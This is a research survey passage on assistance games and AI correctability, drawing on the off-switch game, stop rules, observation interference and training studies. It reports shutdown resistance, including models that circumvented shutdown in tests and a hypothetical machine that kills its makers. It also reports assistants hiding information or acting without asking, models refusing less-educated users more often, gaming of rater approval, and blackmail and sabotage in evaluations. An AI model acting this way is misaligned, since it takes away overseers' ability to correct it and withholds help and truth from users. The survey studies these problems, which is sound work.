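Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a machine could become just as unresponsive to correction through learning alone, even if its code has no errors. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains this objection and includes an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell.

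In the blog's example, a machine thinks that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, each with equal probability. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The machine concludes that people don't want blue paperclips, which leaves two theories. To put numbers on its options, suppose that giving people what they want is worth 100 and giving them the other item is worth nothing. If the machine lets them switch it off, they can achieve 60 on their own. If it stays on, finding out what they want costs 5:

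| The machine's option | Expected value by its own estimate |
|---|---|
| Make red paperclips, or make yellow staples | 50 |
| Make half of each | 50 |
| Let people switch it off | 60 |
| Stay on, find out what they want, and make that | 95 |

Without the last row, the machine would let people switch it off, and more uncertainty would give it more reason to. With a hundred equally likely theories, a guess would be worth only 1, while being switched off would still be worth 60. But staying on to learn would still be worth 95 if learning reduced the payoff by the same amount as before. "The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges that its model leaves this option out.

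Once the machine has learned everything it considers worth learning, it expects to learn nothing from being corrected. Yudkowsky stresses that it may still be uncertain at that point. It averages over any doubt that further evidence can't settle, and acts on the average. Because it can foresee reaching this point, it already has a reason to protect itself from being switched off.

If one of the two theories is true, this resistance is good for people, who get 95 instead of 60. If both are false, it is dangerous. In the blog's example, people have managed to make a machine care about their favourite colour but nothing else they want. When they try to shut it down, it asks for their favourite colour, learns that it is red, kills them all and fills the universe with red paperclips.

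Russell replied that a machine could be certain of something so wrong only if its designers had given every other theory a probability of zero. He added that if the prior missed the truth but included a theory only 0.1% away from it, people would still get at least 99.9% of what they could have had, which would probably be far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky answered that any learning rule people now know how to state would settle far from human values.

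Astral Codex Ten suggests that the main question is whether the machine could end up with a wrong model that can't be corrected. In the example of the misread habit at the paperclip desk, a robot with the wrong human model only grew surer of its mistake as it watched, which shows that this could happen even if the robot's prior excludes nothing. The example supports Yudkowsky's claim that such an error is possible, but not his view of how bad it would be. Several experiments with imperfect human models found moderate losses, and neither man offers evidence about how large the error would be in a very capable machine.

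Russell also applied the off-switch argument to a machine's option to stay on and observe people. Observing is also an action, so a machine that isn't sure people would allow it should announce its plan and wait for an answer. But this holds only if the machine expects the answer to be reliable.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, calculates how reliable it might need to be. An assistant is thinking of booking a hotel for Alice, and its belief about what this is worth to her is spread evenly between −10 and 90. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If the assistant lets her decide, and she gives the wrong answer with probability ε, the expected value is

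40.5 − 41ε.

This falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Errors at that rate are easy to imagine, since Alice may lie or deceive herself, or the assistant may mishear her.

Neth uses the example to separate learning from deferring. At ε = 2%, leaving the decision to Alice is worth about 39.7. Hearing her answer and then choosing is worth 40, because the assistant would book the hotel whatever she said. The principle that free information never hurts therefore gives the assistant a reason to listen to her, but not to obey her. Whether it obeys depends on its prior, and the off switch was meant to protect people from designers who got things like the prior wrong. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that a machine whose goals match the person's may also resist shutdown because it knows something she doesn't.

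Russell and Yudkowsky disagree less about what success would look like. Russell compares a rule for learning values to an algorithm for square roots, which is progress over guessing the root of a huge number. Yudkowsky accepts that a correct rule is probably much simpler than a full list of human values. But he says that finding the correct rule would give people a machine that needs no correction, and that they still couldn't correct a machine whose designers had got the rule slightly wrong.

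### A signal in one block

A machine can be impossible to correct even when it is still uncertain about what a person wants, trusts her, and considers her true goal possible. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac show this with a person and a robot building a shape together from four blocks.

Two blocks are already stacked. The person places the third block and the robot places the fourth. She wants a wide shape, with both remaining blocks at the side. The robot thinks she may instead want a tall L, with one more block on top and one at the side. Each block in the right place adds 1 to the score and each misplaced block subtracts 1.

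A robot that reads her literally assumes that she places her block as if she were working alone. If she wanted the wide shape, she would have to put it at the side. If she wanted the tall one, either place would do, so she would choose the side half the time. Let b be the robot's prior probability that she wants the wide shape. When she puts her block at the side, Bayes' rule raises this to

b · 1 / (b · 1 + (1 − b) · ½) = 2b / (1 + b).

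The calculation already assumes she is perfectly rational, so the robot can't raise its belief above this by assuming she is more rational. It completes the wide shape only if its belief is above 1/2, which requires b to be above 1/3.

If b is 0.2, she gets the wrong shape whatever she does. If she puts her block at the side, the robot's belief in the wide shape rises to 1/3, so the robot still favours the tall shape and completes it by putting its block on top. If she puts her block on top, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block at the side.

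Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy is a robot that reads her act as a signal. It assumes that she has predicted how a literal robot would respond to each act, and has chosen with that in mind. The literal robot in this reasoning is noisily rational, so it sometimes puts its block in the place it considers worse. If b is 0.2 and this imagined robot has a rationality of 1, her two acts have these expected values:

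| Her act | If she wants the wide shape | If she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Block at the side | 0.68 | 1.32 |
| Block on top | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Someone who wants the wide shape does best by choosing the side, and someone who wants the tall shape does best by choosing the top, so a block at the side now means she wants the wide shape. If the robot assumes she is perfectly rational, that one block makes it certain, and it completes the wide shape however low b was, as long as b wasn't zero.

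The result depends heavily on that assumption about rationality. With the values in the table, a robot that assumes she is noisily rational with β = 1 reaches a belief of only 0.31 after seeing the block at the side, and still builds the wrong shape. With β = 5, it reaches 0.71 and builds the right one. The signal also depends on the imagined robot's mistakes. A literal robot that never made mistakes would complete the tall shape after either act, so a person who wanted that shape would have no reason to prefer the top.

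She also has to know the code. Suppose that one person in five wants the wide shape, so that b is correct, and compare people who signal with people who place their block as if they were alone. The average rewards are:

| | She ignores the robot | She signals |
|---|---|---|
| Robot reads her literally | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Robot reads a signal | 1.2 | 2 |

The signal-reading robot does worst with people who ignore it, because half of those who want the tall shape put their block at the side. Milli and Dragan's theorem predicts this order. A person who ignores the robot still has the control that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac emphasise, since one of her available acts always gets her the shape she wants, but this helps her only if she knows which act it is.

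Their proof that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result covers a special class of games, in which each goal has its own acts that signal it and the person loses nothing by signalling. The block game with two goals meets these conditions, but the office-supply game doesn't, because three acts can't distinguish infinitely many values of θ.

### A fixed rule for stopping

Signals can convey only goals that the robot already considers. If the person wanted a tower, with both blocks on top, the signal-reading robot would see her put her block on top, conclude that she wanted the L, and put its own block at the side. She would need a way to stop it that didn't depend on its list of goals.

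Carey proposes a small module that detects the stop order and overrides the rest of the machine, with code simple enough for programmers to verify. The machine should have no incentive to remove the module and a small incentive to keep it, even if its reward formula, its prior or its list of possible actions is wrong. The module must still work for the order to take effect, but the machine's entire model of the person no longer has to be correct.

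*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows how a designer could write such a rule into the machine's goal. A finite bonus for obeying isn't enough. If the bonus is 25 and each task is worth 10, the machine will obey when one task is at stake but not when three are. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks it takes to make the machine disobey. An infinite bonus would make all obedient plans equally good, so the machine would no longer prefer good work to bad.

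Another approach ranks outcomes the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The machine first selects the options that comply with the person's instruction about shutdown, and only then considers her tasks to choose among them. It can still learn about the tasks from her and defer to her when it is unsure. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also guarantees correctability in an adapted off-switch game, and *The Oversight Game* notes that this approach doesn't require the machine to be uncertain about preferences.

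Benavoli and colleagues advise designers to build in the stop rule and let the machine learn only the rest. If the records of a person's choices don't show when she asked for a shutdown, the machine learns only whether she more often preferred it on or off. It may then resist being switched off, or try to cause its own shutdown, whatever she says. But their model takes her instruction as given, so it doesn't cover a machine that could influence whether she gives one.

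Experiments with language models show that telling a machine to stop differs from building in a rule that it must. Thorstad describes a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. When the prompt told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. A team at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad concludes that clear requests usually work, and that the study provides little evidence about cases where a catastrophe is at stake. None of these models had a person's reward as its payoff, so the results don't test inferred deference in an assistance game either.

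A fixed rule has a drawback, because people sometimes give the wrong order. In Carey's game the drawback is small. Suppose the person gets the stop order wrong 10% of the time, either by halting a good act or by letting a bad one through. Suppose also, in favor of a machine without the rule, that it would see through every mistaken order to stop a good act. The rule is still worth having if the chance of a sign error is above about 0.4%, because the harm it can prevent is 25 times the benefit it can block. If she could lose only 2 from the risky act, the chance would have to be above 11%.

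Some other ways of preventing resistance sacrifice more good than a stop rule, which takes effect only when somebody gives the order. Thorstad discusses agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference about how long they run. Given a choice between a short run and a long one, such an agent aims to choose each half the time, even if the long run would let it do far more good.

The rule also needs support from outside the machine. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) cites two further conditions from later work by Carey and Everitt. The machine must keep people informed enough to know when to stop it, and stopping it must do no harm. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of an aeroplane's autopilot, which is safe to switch off because a qualified pilot is on board.

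A designer who adds the rule concedes that concern and uncertainty aren't enough to make a machine correctable. The machine will stop even when it correctly calculates that the person would be better off if it continued. In Darwall's terms, this is closer to respecting her wishes than to caring for her good. A self-driving car with such a rule would have to obey a toddler who had the switch. Stopping the machine also doesn't correct its model. Carey's faulty machine still has the wrong sign in its formula after the person switches it off, and a programmer has to find the error before anyone can safely switch it on again.

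## What a caring assistant may withhold from the person it helps

A rule that makes a machine stop on request protects a person only if she knows when to tell it to stop. Yet even an assistant that shares her reward completely may have reason to hide something from her when the two know different things. If she were rational and decided alone, free information would never hurt her, and the assistant would have no reason to hide it, since anything that improved her decisions would also raise its own payoff.

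### When neither side sees everything

In the original assistance game, both players see the full state of the world and only θ is hidden. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, let each player see only part of the state. They add a set of possible observations for each player and a function

O(oᴴ, oᴿ | s′, aᴴ, aᴿ),

which gives the probability that the person observes oᴴ and the machine observes oᴿ when their acts have led to state s′. The machine's own act appears in this formula, so the machine can influence what she sees.

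An act by the machine interferes with the person's observations if another act would have had the same effect on the world and brought the same immediate reward, but given her a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first, perhaps with the help of a coin toss, without knowing the true state. This definition of interference leaves out cases where the machine has to choose between informing her and getting something done.

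Partial observability doesn't always lead to secrecy. Suppose a machine installs software on a remote computer where logging is off, and the installation works half the time. A person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average. The best machine therefore turns on logging, which reveals its own failures. Emmons and colleagues prove that a machine never needs to interfere with what a person observes if it knows nothing that the person doesn't. They contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, where Lang and colleagues found an incentive to hide error messages.

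### Three reasons to interfere

A machine may hide some information from a person to convey other information. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a person asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, a software package. Only some versions work with her other software, and the machine knows which ones but can communicate only by removing entries from the list. If two of five available versions are compatible, a random choice from the full list works 40% of the time. If the machine removes the three incompatible versions, any choice works, even if she doesn't know that it edited the list.

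Each removal takes information away, but a person who knows that the machine removes exactly the incompatible versions can tell from the short list which ones are compatible, so the policy as a whole gives her information. Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for whole policies, and prove that there is always an optimal pair of strategies without interference in this sense. The machine also doesn't need to edit the list if it can tell her which versions work, though Emmons and colleagues caution that real messages take time to read and that people may misunderstand them.

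Interference can also help a machine learn what she wants. Suppose she chooses between two computers for a job today, and the machine will choose one for her later. She cares a lot about whether a computer has graphics chips or ordinary processors, and a little about the processor's brand. Both of today's computers have ordinary processors, so her choice would reveal only which brand she prefers. But if the machine makes one look like a graphics computer on her screen, her choice reveals the preference that matters more.

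Suppose the right brand is worth 1 today, the right type of computer is worth 10 later, and the machine has no information about either preference. If it shows her the truth, she gets 1 today and an average of 5 later, for a total of 6. If it disguises one computer, she gets her preferred brand only by chance, worth an average of 0.5, but she gets the full 10 later, for a total of 10.5.

She could make the trick unnecessary by using her choice as a code, for instance by taking the first computer whenever she prefers graphics chips. Emmons and colleagues consider this implausible, because she and the machine would have to agree on the code beforehand and she would have to ignore her preference between the computers in front of her. Letting her state her preference is easier, although answering a question before every decision would be tiresome.

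The remaining reason is that people make mistakes. For example, a person might have to choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth nothing, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual would tell her which setting is better and by how much. A summary would tell her only which is better, so she would expect that setting to be worth 4.

A perfectly rational person picks the better setting whether she reads the manual or the summary. A noisily rational person with β = 1 picks the worse one 27% of the time when the difference is 1, about 2% of the time when it is 4, and almost never when it is 7. She gets 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary, so the machine gives her the summary. In Emmons and colleagues' calculation she understands both documents perfectly, although they describe the manual as easier to misinterpret.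 The summary helps because she would choose more carelessly if she learned that little was at stake.

What removes the incentive differs from case to case:

| Why the machine interferes | If she plays optimally | If the two can communicate freely | If one judges the whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| To tell her what it knows | Remains | Disappears | No longer counts as interference |
| To learn what she wants | Disappears | Disappears | Remains if she simply picks her favourite |
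| To make her choice easier | Disappears | Remains | Remains |

### Why this need not be deception

Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because interference doesn't necessarily give the person false beliefs. If she knows the machine's policy, she can account for the interference. Her beliefs then stay calibrated, meaning that things she considers 70% likely turn out to be true 70% of the time. Interference makes her less certain without making her systematically wrong. She doesn't need to know the exact policy, as long as she has calibrated beliefs about which policies the machine might follow.

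This defence is weakest in the example of the disguised computer. Suppose that half of the lists showing a graphics computer are fakes. A person who knew this would give each such list even odds of being real and still choose by type, since on a fake list both choices are equally good on average. But someone who trusted the screen would hold a false belief half the time, and the machine's plan would work just as well on her. "Interference" is too mild a word for this when people don't know how their assistant behaves. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when they interfere and let them override it.

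### Informing or shielding

To measure how much an assistant should hide, Emmons and colleagues simulated a person choosing among five products. Each product has two attributes, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The person sees one attribute of every product, and the machine sees the other attribute of some of them. The machine can hide products from her, and she then makes a noisily rational choice among the rest, based only on the attribute she sees. However many products it hides, the machine does best to hide those with the lowest estimated worth, counting an attribute it can't see as 0.5.

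Hiding a product lets the machine use what it knows, but wastes what she knows about that product. When the machine had no private information, every additional hidden product lowered the reward. The more it knew, the more it paid to hide. The researchers also varied her rationality while the machine saw its attribute for two products. At the two extremes, the average rewards work out as follows:

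| Products hidden | She chooses at random | She never makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

A machine that models her as choosing at random hides four products, which amounts to choosing for her. If she in fact never makes a mistake, she gets a reward of 1.21, when she could have had 1.35 by choosing among four. The machine's objective and the weight it gives her reward are the same in both columns. Whether it informs her or shields her depends on its estimate of her fallibility, and too high an estimate leads it to hide products needlessly. A machine that wrongly models her as infallible also reduces her reward, because it hides only one product and she gets 1.05 instead of 1.21.

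However, exaggerating her fallibility doesn't always make the machine more secretive. In the example of the two settings, it has the reverse effect:

| Her β | Value with the full manual | Value with the summary |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.08 | 2.76 |
| 1 | 3.86 | 3.93 |
| 3 | 3.98 | 4.00 |

She is better off with the manual if her β is below about 0.77. Someone that careless often gets even important choices wrong, so it helps her to know when a lot is at stake. With β = 0.2, she picks the better setting 80% of the time if she knows it is worth 7, but only 69% if she expects it to be worth 4. A machine that mistook a careful person for a careless one would therefore tell her more than it needed to. Emmons and colleagues prove that in a single decision of this kind, more information never hurts a person whose β is low enough. In the product game, by contrast, the machine hides options, and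 someone who chooses at random benefits whenever it hides a poor one.

Research on sellers gives another reason not to assume that fallible people need shielding. *Less Rational, More Transparent* (Feng, Ho and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that wants users to accept an offer and decides how much to tell them about it. The paper confirms that a noisily rational person can do worse with more information, though in its example she loses only about 0.1% of her expected value. Its main result is that the platform should tell less rational users at least as much as rational ones. If buyers are perfectly rational, the platform does best by giving a quality badge to so many products that the badge is only just persuasive. A noisily rational buyer who is only just persuaded buys half the time, so the platform gains by reserving the badge for better products. Openness is therefore a poor test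 of concern, because a buyer's fallibility may make a self-interested seller more open and a devoted assistant less open.

People's willingness to be honest also depends on how fragile they think someone is. In *I Like the Food You Made!* (Cantarero, Byrka and colleagues, 2022), 455 people saw a stranger's failed dish and chose between telling the cook that it looked nice and saying that it didn't. Among those who read that the cook handled failure badly, 55% chose the kind lie, compared with 38% of those who read that the cook handled it well. The share was highest, at 59%, for cooks who handled failure badly but wanted to improve, even though they could have used honest criticism.

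Stronger concern can make people less honest too. In the experiments in *Lying Because We Care* (Lupoli, Jampol and Oveis, 2017), participants led to feel compassion for the writer of a poor essay gave that writer more inflated feedback, partly because they put more weight on preventing emotional harm. Both studies concern outright falsehoods, which go further than interference, but they make it hard to argue that caring about people as a person does would be enough to make a machine open with them.

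Chatbots have withheld information from people they treated as less able. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies of users in front of multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus, a model from that year, refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the biography described a less educated non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. It sometimes gave the user's background as the reason for refusing questions it answered for others. Models can also misjudge people in the other direction, and *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) cites a finding that they overestimate how rational people are. Neither result comes from a system whose payoff was the user's reward, so they don't show how the assistant in an assistance game would act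 on such misjudgements.

### Acting without asking

Private information can also give a machine a reason not to consult the person. In the original off-switch game, the person knew everything that mattered, so the machine lost nothing by waiting for her decision. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps the shared payoff and the perfectly rational person but lets each side know something the other doesn't.

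In their main example, a machine has some code that would delete files from a person's computer. She knows which version of the operating system she has. The machine knows whether the code is of the legacy or the modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0. Running it is worth:

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
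| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always asks, she refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. Her expected reward is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the machine instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, her expected reward is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 1.75. No other pair of strategies does as well. A machine that shares her reward therefore acts without asking a perfectly rational person half the time, and in half of those cases the code it runs leaves her worse off.

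The problem disappears if the machine can tell her which type of code it has. She then allows only the two good combinations, which raises her expected reward to 2, and the machine can defer to her every time. Garber and colleagues prove that deferring is always optimal when the machine can pass on everything it has observed. But if it can pass on only part of that, then in some games a machine that always defers will hardly ever do so once it can send one more message.

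Telling her more about her own situation can also backfire. In another version of the example, there are three equally likely systems and two equally likely types of code:

| Her system | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Giving the person more information can leave her better off and still lead the machine to consult her less. Suppose she sees only the first digit of the version number. She can't tell 1.0 from 1.1, and running the code on those two is worth −0.75 on average, so she allows it only on version 2.0. The machine's best policy is then to ask every time, which gives her 1 on average. If she sees the full number, the machine's best policy is to run code A without asking and to ask only about code B, which she refuses on version 1.0. This avoids the −5 outcome and runs the code in every other case, which raises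 her average to 8/6, or about 1.33. If the machine still asked every time, she would get only 7/6.

Garber and colleagues show that the result also holds for a person who reads nothing into the machine's decision to ask and considers only what she has seen herself. Giving such a person more information can even lower the reward, so the machine may again have a reason to keep her less informed.

These examples assume a single round in which asking costs nothing, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

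Garber and colleagues see reason to object even to a machine that bypasses a person only when this gives her a higher expected reward, because the payoff may not capture everything she wants. In the file example, the payoffs reflect deleted files and crashes, but not whether she minds a program running code on her computer without permission. If she does mind, the machine will still run legacy code without asking her first, so she has no chance to refuse.

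## What stays fixed when the assistant is trained

In the games described so far, the machine maximises the person's reward because the game is defined that way. A working assistant is usually a neural network, and its behaviour comes from training. Designers can write the person's reward into the training process, but the trained network may not pursue it in situations that training never covered. "By construction" therefore applies to the specification, and how closely the network follows that specification depends on how the designers train it.

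### An assistant that builds houses

Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game takes place in a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, each containing one of ten kinds of block, including air. The person and the assistant can both move around, place blocks and break them, but only the person sees θ, the blueprint of a house. The reward for a move is the amount by which it reduces the minimum number of steps needed to turn the current structure into the blueprint, so a correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. If the assistant is 70% sure that a block is right, placing it has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Below 50%, the assistant does better to leave the cell alone.

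The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The assistant easily learned to build a known house but built almost nothing when it had to guess the house. Most blocks are wrong early in training, so it learned to stop placing them. Rewarding the assistant only for its own moves made it build slightly more, but removed the shared payoff that defines the game. The researchers warn that this change could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

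Their own method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and Go by combining search with a neural network. AlphaZero can search because it knows the rules and the score. The building assistant knows neither the person's next move nor the blueprint, so its network has to predict both. It also suggests moves for the assistant and estimates future reward. To choose a move, the program runs many imagined continuations:

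1. It picks a move for the assistant, favouring moves that the network suggests or that did well in earlier continuations.
2. It draws the person's move from the network's prediction.
3. It scores both moves with the reward formula, averaged over the blueprints that the network considers possible.
4. When it reaches a position it hasn't examined before, it adds the network's estimate of future reward and credits the total to the moves that led there.

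The program then favours the move it tried most often. It uses the predicted blueprint as the belief b, without applying Bayes' rule. The researchers know the blueprint in each training game and adjust the network to give that blueprint a higher probability.

The person in these training games is a simulation. To build it, the researchers recorded five people building houses over 18 sessions, working alone in half the sessions and with an experienced player's help in the other half. A network trained to imitate these recordings predicted people's moves well but built too slowly, completing 41% of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80% for people. Adding a search for moves that advance the blueprint raised this to 75%, with little loss of accuracy. A noisily rational model completed 99% but predicted people's moves much less accurately.

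The researchers compared the assistant with two others. One predicted the builder's next move and made it, much as a code-completion tool does, and the other also learned to imitate the human helper. With a simulated builder, the results were:

| Assistant | Blocks the builder placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2.3% |
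| Imitates a human helper | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Sixteen people then built houses alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. They placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the expert. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero often broke the other wrong ones, although nobody had programmed it to treat a broken block as a correction. The study didn't include an assistant trained on human feedback, partly because it is hard to judge whether a single step to the left was helpful.

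The parts of this game have different origins:

| Part of the game | What it is here | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Reward formula | Progress towards the blueprint | The researchers |
| Θ | Arrangements of ten kinds of block | The researchers |
| Prior over θ | Houses that people built for an earlier project | Data |
| Human model | Imitation combined with search | Data and the researchers |
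| Belief | Predicted blueprint | Training with the simulated person |
| Choice of move | Suggested moves, estimated reward and search | Training, with a search procedure from the researchers |

The reward formula is right in this experiment because the researchers told people which house to build. Outside the laboratory, somebody would have to find a formula that fits what people want.

Another test separates the specified payoff from what training on it produces. During search, the program contains the payoff, since step 3 applies the reward formula. The researchers turned off the search and had the assistant follow the network's suggestions directly, and it did just as well. Without search, the assistant doesn't calculate anybody's reward. The payoff remains only as a tendency to make the kinds of moves that scored well in training, with houses and builders like those in the data.

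### Guarantees for two learners

AssistanceZero comes with experimental results but no proof that it will do well with a new person. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove such a guarantee for their repeated game, in which the assistant sees the reward after each round. They measure performance by assistance regret:

α · (total reward of the best fixed pair of strategies) − (total reward the two actually earned)

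The best pair is the one that, in hindsight, would have done best over all the rounds. The guarantee holds for α = 1 − 1/e, the 63% mentioned earlier. If the best pair would have earned 900 over 1,000 rounds, the target is about 569, and two players who earned 500 would have a regret of 69.

Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret (the total shortfall after T rounds) grows no faster than T^(3/4), so the average shortfall per round shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4). Reducing the bound on that average to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. If the two players agree beforehand on a code that translates sequences of the person's acts into strategies for the assistant, regret grows no faster than T^(1/2), and the same reduction takes 100 times as many rounds.

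The person also has to learn, using a prescribed algorithm. Before each round, the algorithm uses all her earlier preferences to choose a joint plan for both players, as if she controlled them both. She then follows her part of the plan, and the assistant learns its part by trial and error. Their regret arises mainly because the joint plan may fall short of the best one and because the assistant needs time to catch up whenever the plan changes. The person's algorithm is therefore designed to change the plan rarely, and the assistant's to adapt quickly.

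The assistant could use any of many learning algorithms, but the guarantee requires the person to follow a particular one, which few people would do. It also requires her sequence of preferences to be fixed before play begins, so it doesn't cover an assistant whose behaviour changes what she wants. It applies only if the number the assistant receives is her actual reward.

### Approval and reward

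Chatbot developers usually have only people's comparisons of answers to work from. They fit a reward model to these comparisons and train the chatbot to produce answers that the model scores highly.

Training on feedback is arguably an approximate solution to an assistance game. The comparisons are the person's acts, the human model assumes noisy rationality, the reward model is an estimate of θ, and the answer is the machine's act. Shah and colleagues found that assistance and reward learning are equivalent when all communication comes before the machine acts, as it does in training on feedback.

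A user keeps communicating after the reward model is finished. The chatbot can respond to what she writes, but training has shaped its responses to please the people who compared earlier answers. Laidlaw and colleagues add that these people usually judge one reply at a time. This discourages clarifying questions, which may help only several replies later, and gives the chatbot little reason to remain uncertain about the user's goal.

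Approval also differs from reward because people can approve only of what they see. If o(s) is what a rater sees when the true state is s, training on feedback aims to maximise

E[approval(o(s))],

whereas an assistance game maximises

E[R(s; θ)].

Suppose a chatbot can write a program in one of two ways. The first works 70% of the time and shows an error message when it fails. The second works 60% of the time and never shows an error message, even when it fails. If raters approve of any program that runs without an error message, they approve of the first 70% of the time and the second every time, so training on their approval favours the second. But a user who needs a working program is better off with the first.

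Laidlaw and colleagues outline an alternative that they haven't tried. Messages would be the moves in the game, and θ would come from a large collection of written task descriptions. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge at the end whether the chatbot had completed the task. For programming, tests hidden from the user could replace the judge, giving the chatbot a reason to look for bugs the user hadn't noticed. The chatbot would gain nothing by fooling the user, but an answer that fooled the judge would still score well. The collection of tasks would also replace Θ, and like Θ it might leave out something that people want.

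### When a preference is in doubt

In an assistance game, the machine acts on a preference when the evidence for it is strong and may ask when the evidence is weak. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models do the same. In one example, a user establishes a preference by saying that she prefers savoury food, makes it uncertain by later mentioning that she is exploring local bakeries, and finally revises it by saying that she has come to enjoy something sweet.

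The researchers first asked people which replies they preferred in 500 such dialogues. When a preference was established, people chose a reply that simply acted on it in 90% of cases. When the preference was uncertain, they chose such a reply in only 8.5% of cases, and mostly preferred the assistant to ask, check, or offer options.

They then tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, on more than 25,000 turns of conversation with simulated users in five languages. In one test, a model chose among four replies, two of which were suitable. In the other, it wrote its own:

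| The user's preference is | Chose a suitable reply | Wrote a suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 90.3% | 83.1% |
| Uncertain | 82.4% | 36.9% |
| Revised | 83.5% | 47.9% |

By default, the models mostly kept acting on the old preference. When the researchers specified which kind of reply to write, the models wrote it 95% of the time, so they could carry out a suitable strategy but often failed to choose one. General instructions and worked examples didn't solve the problem. They tended to make the models more cautious in all cases, which improved replies when a preference was doubtful but worsened them when it was settled.

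The researchers also examined the internal activity of four of the smaller models. About 80% of the time, a simple classifier could tell from this activity whether the preference was established, uncertain or revised; guessing would have been right a third of the time. It could also often predict the kind of reply the model was about to write. But the signal for the preference's status was almost unrelated to the signal for the reply, and removing or amplifying it hardly changed the replies.

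In an assistance game, the machine's belief about what the person wants determines its choice of act by definition. In these language models, information about the user's preference was present but had little effect on the choice of reply. Dey and colleagues then trained the four models with an extra reward for connecting that information to the reply. The share of suitable replies rose from 48% before training to 65.5%, compared with 55.5% after ordinary reinforcement learning. Real conversations could give different results, because language models played the users and judged the replies, although people checked a sample.

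To decide whether to ask about a preference, an assistant may need to know why it is uncertain. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (An, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) proposes that home assistants also keep track of the reasons for their uncertainty. Suppose an assistant estimates a 60% chance that a woman wants the lights dimmed. If that figure comes from other households, asking her would help. If she has dimmed them on six evenings out of ten for months, she may have no fixed preference, and more questions would mostly annoy her. The assistant could then choose an option that is easy to reverse. The paper reports no experiments, but the distinction matters for an assistance game with a fixed θ, because a designer who treats all variation in a person's choices as noise assumes that the person has a stable preference.

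### How far trained dispositions carry

Some developers now describe the values they want a model to have in a document instead of a reward formula. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its model Claude, and the company uses it in training. A document can cover much more than a formula, but the model still has to learn those values from examples and other texts.

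*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of doing this. The tests put older Claude models in fictional situations that tempted them to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. At first, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 similar situations in which the assistant resisted the temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with more data.

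They got the same result with about one twenty-eighth as much data by training the model on conversations where a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave thoughtful advice. This model also did better on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on situations like those in the test had improved the test score without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits, so a developer who relied on the test would have overestimated the improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such situations, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models.

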